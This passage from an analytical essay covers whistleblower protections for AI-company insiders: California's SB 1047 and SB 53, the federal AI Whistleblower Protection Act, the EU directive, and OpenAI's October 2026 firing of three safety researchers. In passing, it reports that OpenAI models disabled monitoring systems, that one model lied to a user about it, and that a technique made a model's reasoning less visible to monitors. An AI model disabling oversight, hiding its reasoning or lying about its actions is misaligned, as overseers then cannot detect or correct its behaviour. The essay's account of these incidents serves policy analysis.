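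This comparison rests on only ten cases. If ease had nothing to do with speed, there would be a 1 in 120 chance that the three remedies that were easy to adopt would also be the three quickest. But a remedy can look easy in hindsight, once a company has adopted it. Two of the three cases also involved company documents, so it is unclear whether Meta and OpenAI acted because the remedy was easy or because the evidence was undeniable. And since seven of the ten cases concern OpenAI, the pattern may reflect its managers more than AI companies in general.

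### The disclosures nobody heard about

A larger list would not solve the problem, because every such list leaves out the disclosures that never became public. Some employees must have complained to a manager, heard nothing and given up. Others may have told a reporter who couldn't confirm the story. "The OpenAI Files" is, according to its compilers, the most comprehensive collection of its kind, but Nolan describes it as assembled from court papers, social media posts, news stories, open letters and other insider accounts. It would therefore miss anyone whose complaint never reached one of those sources.

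Disclosures that failed before the public heard of them are missing from this list, which makes speaking out look more effective than it is. If there were four such failures for each of these ten disclosures, the share with a quick result would fall from three in ten to three in fifty. Nobody knows the real number, so 30% isn't a reliable estimate of an employee's chance of success.

Complaints that were resolved privately are missing too. If an engineer tells her manager that a test is broken and the manager fixes it, no newspaper reports it. Public cases come disproportionately from companies and managers who had already failed to listen, so they are a poor guide to how often private complaints work.

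## Are insiders better protected now, and did these disclosures bring it about?

American law gave most of these insiders little protection, because the conduct that worried them was mostly legal. A company can legally give its testers a week instead of a month, or give a safety team fewer chips than the team hoped for. An employee who reported either to the government would have struggled to find a law that stopped her employer from firing her for it.

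The United States has no general whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover only specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal acts. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act does cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only by government employees, so a scientist at a government AI institute could warn about a model with more legal protection than the engineer who built it.

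In the summer of 2024, insiders who objected to OpenAI's contracts could cite an SEC rule, but the signers of "A Right to Warn" could only ask the companies for promises.

### California tries twice

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, in February 2024. It would have let employees and contractors tell state officials that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer was obeying the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main objections had little to do with whistleblowing. He said the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

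The OpenAI disclosures can't have prompted SB 1047, since Wiener introduced it three months before the exit terms became public. But some of the insiders who made them supported the bill, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, who wrote to the governor and legislative leaders that August.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. At first the bill consisted mostly of whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and he added the safety rules for developers later. That order suggests he had the previous year's disclosures in mind, but the timing is the only evidence for this. He may have kept the part of SB 1047 that had caused the least trouble.

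Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The final text covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Davis draws a similar line around who has a duty to speak, but it makes much less sense as a limit on who is protected, because an engineer who maintains the servers may be the one who notices that anyone can copy the weights.

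SB 53 also requires the danger to be very large. It protects warnings about a specific and substantial danger only if the danger results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for the firing, a chatbot that harms children in separate conversations would rarely kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident.

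SB 53 is more useful when a company breaks its own rules. Because the law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, an employee who reports a broken promise can be reporting a violation of the law. This applies only to promises in the framework, so the GPT-4o testers would have had nothing definite to report.

### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report violations of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, with no 50-casualty threshold. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Insiders would only need to reasonably believe they were right.

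The bill would also bar companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to take such disputes to private arbitration. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement sent disputes to an arbitrator, so former staff might have had to argue retaliation claims in private.

Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward. That seems reasonable for warnings about lawful conduct, because there is often no fine to fund one. But someone who gives up $1 million in equity to report a danger would get no reward from the government, even if they were right.

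The federal bill has the clearest link to the OpenAI disclosures of any measure since 2024. Grassley wrote to Altman about the SEC complaint nine months before he introduced the bill. But he wrote in the same letter that he had been warning about restrictive agreements "for over a decade". The disclosures probably gave him a reason to write a bill specifically for AI companies.

The bill was still pending in Congress on November 5, 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote on these protections. They write that it extends protection to contractors, though according to Legal 500, the original bill already covers them. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which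 any single senator can block.

The bill will expire if it has not passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Grassley will also lose his committee chairmanship, because Democrats won the Senate in November. That loss may not hurt the bill much, since it has supporters in both parties.

A different federal bill could affect the protections that Californians already have. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a draft AI law in June 2026 and then split it up. One part, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state safety laws for the largest models, including California's, according to Trahan's office. The original draft had its own whistleblower protections, so insiders might gain or lose depending on the final wording. Lau, Frame and colleagues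 (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by December Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

In 2024, Trahan and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Altman, citing in footnotes press reports of the insiders' warnings, Altman's dismissal for lack of candor and Toner's explanation of it. The disclosures had therefore also reached a legislator who later drafted AI law, but this doesn't show that she would otherwise have left whistleblowers out.

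### Europe

The European Union had a whistleblower directive by 2019, and its AI Act applies that directive to reports of breaches of the act. The protection took effect in August 2026. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, before Vox first reported on OpenAI's exit terms, so those disclosures did not bring about this protection.

The EU whistleblower directive is broader than SB 53 in most respects. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, whatever their role. It also protects some disclosures to the public, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it still requires a suspected breach of the rules, and it works through the laws of EU countries, so it would probably give little help to an OpenAI employee dismissed in San Francisco, though one in Dublin could use it.

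| Measure | Who could report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Court orders |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Attorney General, federal authorities, or someone inside with authority to act | Court orders and legal fees |
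| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees; contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| EU directive (applied to the AI Act since August 2026) | Almost anyone who learned of a breach through work | The employer or authorities; the public in limited cases | Set by each country, including compensation |

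### What companies promised

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* later in 2024. The policy forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith and confirms that they can go to government agencies. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of those companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so after the press exposed its non-disparagement terms. The exposure probably caused OpenAI to publish the policy, since the company had just had to explain those terms.

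In 2023, before any of the OpenAI cases, Anthropic had planned a way for staff to report breaches of its safety policy. In October 2024 it added a commitment not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage safety warnings. It had already been removing such terms for several months. This commitment is easier to connect to OpenAI's embarrassment than the reporting channel is.

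A company can adopt a policy faster than legislators can pass a law, and the policy can cover concerns they haven't thought of. But the company also investigates complaints, decides whether its own managers retaliated, and can rewrite the policy, so an employee who distrusts the company is likely to distrust the process too.

### Three firings in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff on October 1, 2026: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in for the company. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a programme manager.

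The three safety researchers OpenAI fired had been arguing inside the company about whether people would still be able to monitor its models. Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have written out their working before answering, and a monitor can read that text for signs of bad intentions. The three worried that new designs would make the models more capable but harder to understand. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI has since disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems, and in one of them GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it.

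On September 1, The Information published an article about a secret technique in Astra that made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats. A week later, OpenAI called them to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

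The chats were with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, and OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing him details of its model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company and deny being the source of The Information's article.

They also say they got no written explanation, and each remembers hearing a different one:

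- Korbak says he learned verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking.
- Wang says the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did.

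On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, warning that the firings would make colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what they described. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies ever having fired anyone for raising concerns. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the company did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

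Parts of both accounts are plausible. The three had been raising concerns for months, but OpenAI checked their phones only after the article about Astra, which suggests it was looking for a leaker. The design of an unreleased technique is also a legitimate secret. But disappearing messages are weak evidence. Sutskever, for example, sent his 2023 memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

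A person's complaints can also get them fired indirectly. If a newspaper reports that a model is hard to monitor, the staff who have been saying so at work are obvious suspects for the leak, even if nobody wants to punish them for saying it. Balesni wondered whether the explanation was a bad investigation mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep after a rollercoaster summer". OpenAI could clear up much of this by privately telling each person it fired, in writing, which rule they broke.

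### Congress asks

In their October 29 letter to Altman, Casar and 19 other House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they also wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

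The letter contained 11 sets of questions and a deadline of November 13. No detailed answer seems to have become public. Casar had earlier called OpenAI's August reply about the Hugging Face break-in "insufficient" because it did not include the logs he had requested (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

The lawmakers could not compel an answer because their party was in the minority. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats will control both chambers starting in January and can then issue subpoenas. A subpoena could also help insiders, since a person Congress orders to testify is in a much stronger position than one who volunteers.

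### Letting outsiders in

Independent evaluators could give worried employees another place to take their concerns. On September 12, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give such evaluators the same access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi examined these agreements in detail.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
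| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of some of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
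| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are respectable organisations, and no law required OpenAI to admit them. Apollo's terms also include a decent protection, since OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The assessors still have far less access than an employee. They can't use OpenAI's Slack, the company limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. All three fired researchers objected that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni said that before he left, he had watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all after Altman's pledge.

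The terms are weakest where an insider would need them most, because Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The restriction is a reasonable way to keep one person's mistake or grudge from becoming a published finding, but a tester who says "we skipped half the biology tests" may need a log to back her up. Wang also fears that after the firings employees won't tell the auditors what is going on.

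Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more generous. METR staff get office space and internal tools, and Anthropic employees are supposed to share information with them, but not about model architecture, because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI suspected its researchers of passing the same kind of information to Greenblatt, so its worry about such leaks doesn't in itself show that it had something to hide.

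### Would the new rules have covered them?

| What the person did | SB 53 | The federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's memo to directors | Doubtful | Probably |
| Aschenbrenner's draft, sent to three researchers | No | No |
| Kokotajlo's refusal to sign | Barely | Barely |
| The three researchers' complaints inside OpenAI | Possibly | Probably |
| Their conversations with outside researchers | Probably not | Probably not |

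Aschenbrenner's memo closely fits the federal bill because it warned that foreign spies could take OpenAI's technology. Under SB 53, he would have had to argue that the theft could lead to a catastrophe, which would have been hard to argue about the models OpenAI had in 2023. Neither measure would have protected him for sending out the draft for comments. Even the federal bill would have helped him only if he could show that the memo contributed to his firing, which OpenAI denies.

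Kokotajlo would have gained very little from these measures. He resigned, so there was no firing to challenge, and he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public. The measures protect reports to officials and bosses, but not public criticism such as posts on LessWrong. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop safety staff from making protected reports, but OpenAI could still offer someone money for a promise not to criticise it in the press. The next person in his position can rely mainly on the promises OpenAI made after Vox published its contracts.

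SB 53 had been in force for nine months when OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang, so their case is less hypothetical. Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees because they were safety researchers, but Wang's position is less certain. Their talks with METR and Greenblatt were not reports to an official, although OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. Their complaints to managers might qualify, if they had reasonable cause to see a specific and substantial danger. That would have been hard to argue in 2024 and is easier now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company, but "we may lose the ability to notice misbehaviour" still describes a weakness in the defences more than a particular danger.

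If a court accepted that the three former employees' complaints were protected and had contributed to their firings, OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. It would have to show a judge what each of them did and which policy that violated, not just cite a breach of trust. None of the three says they have been given that much detail.
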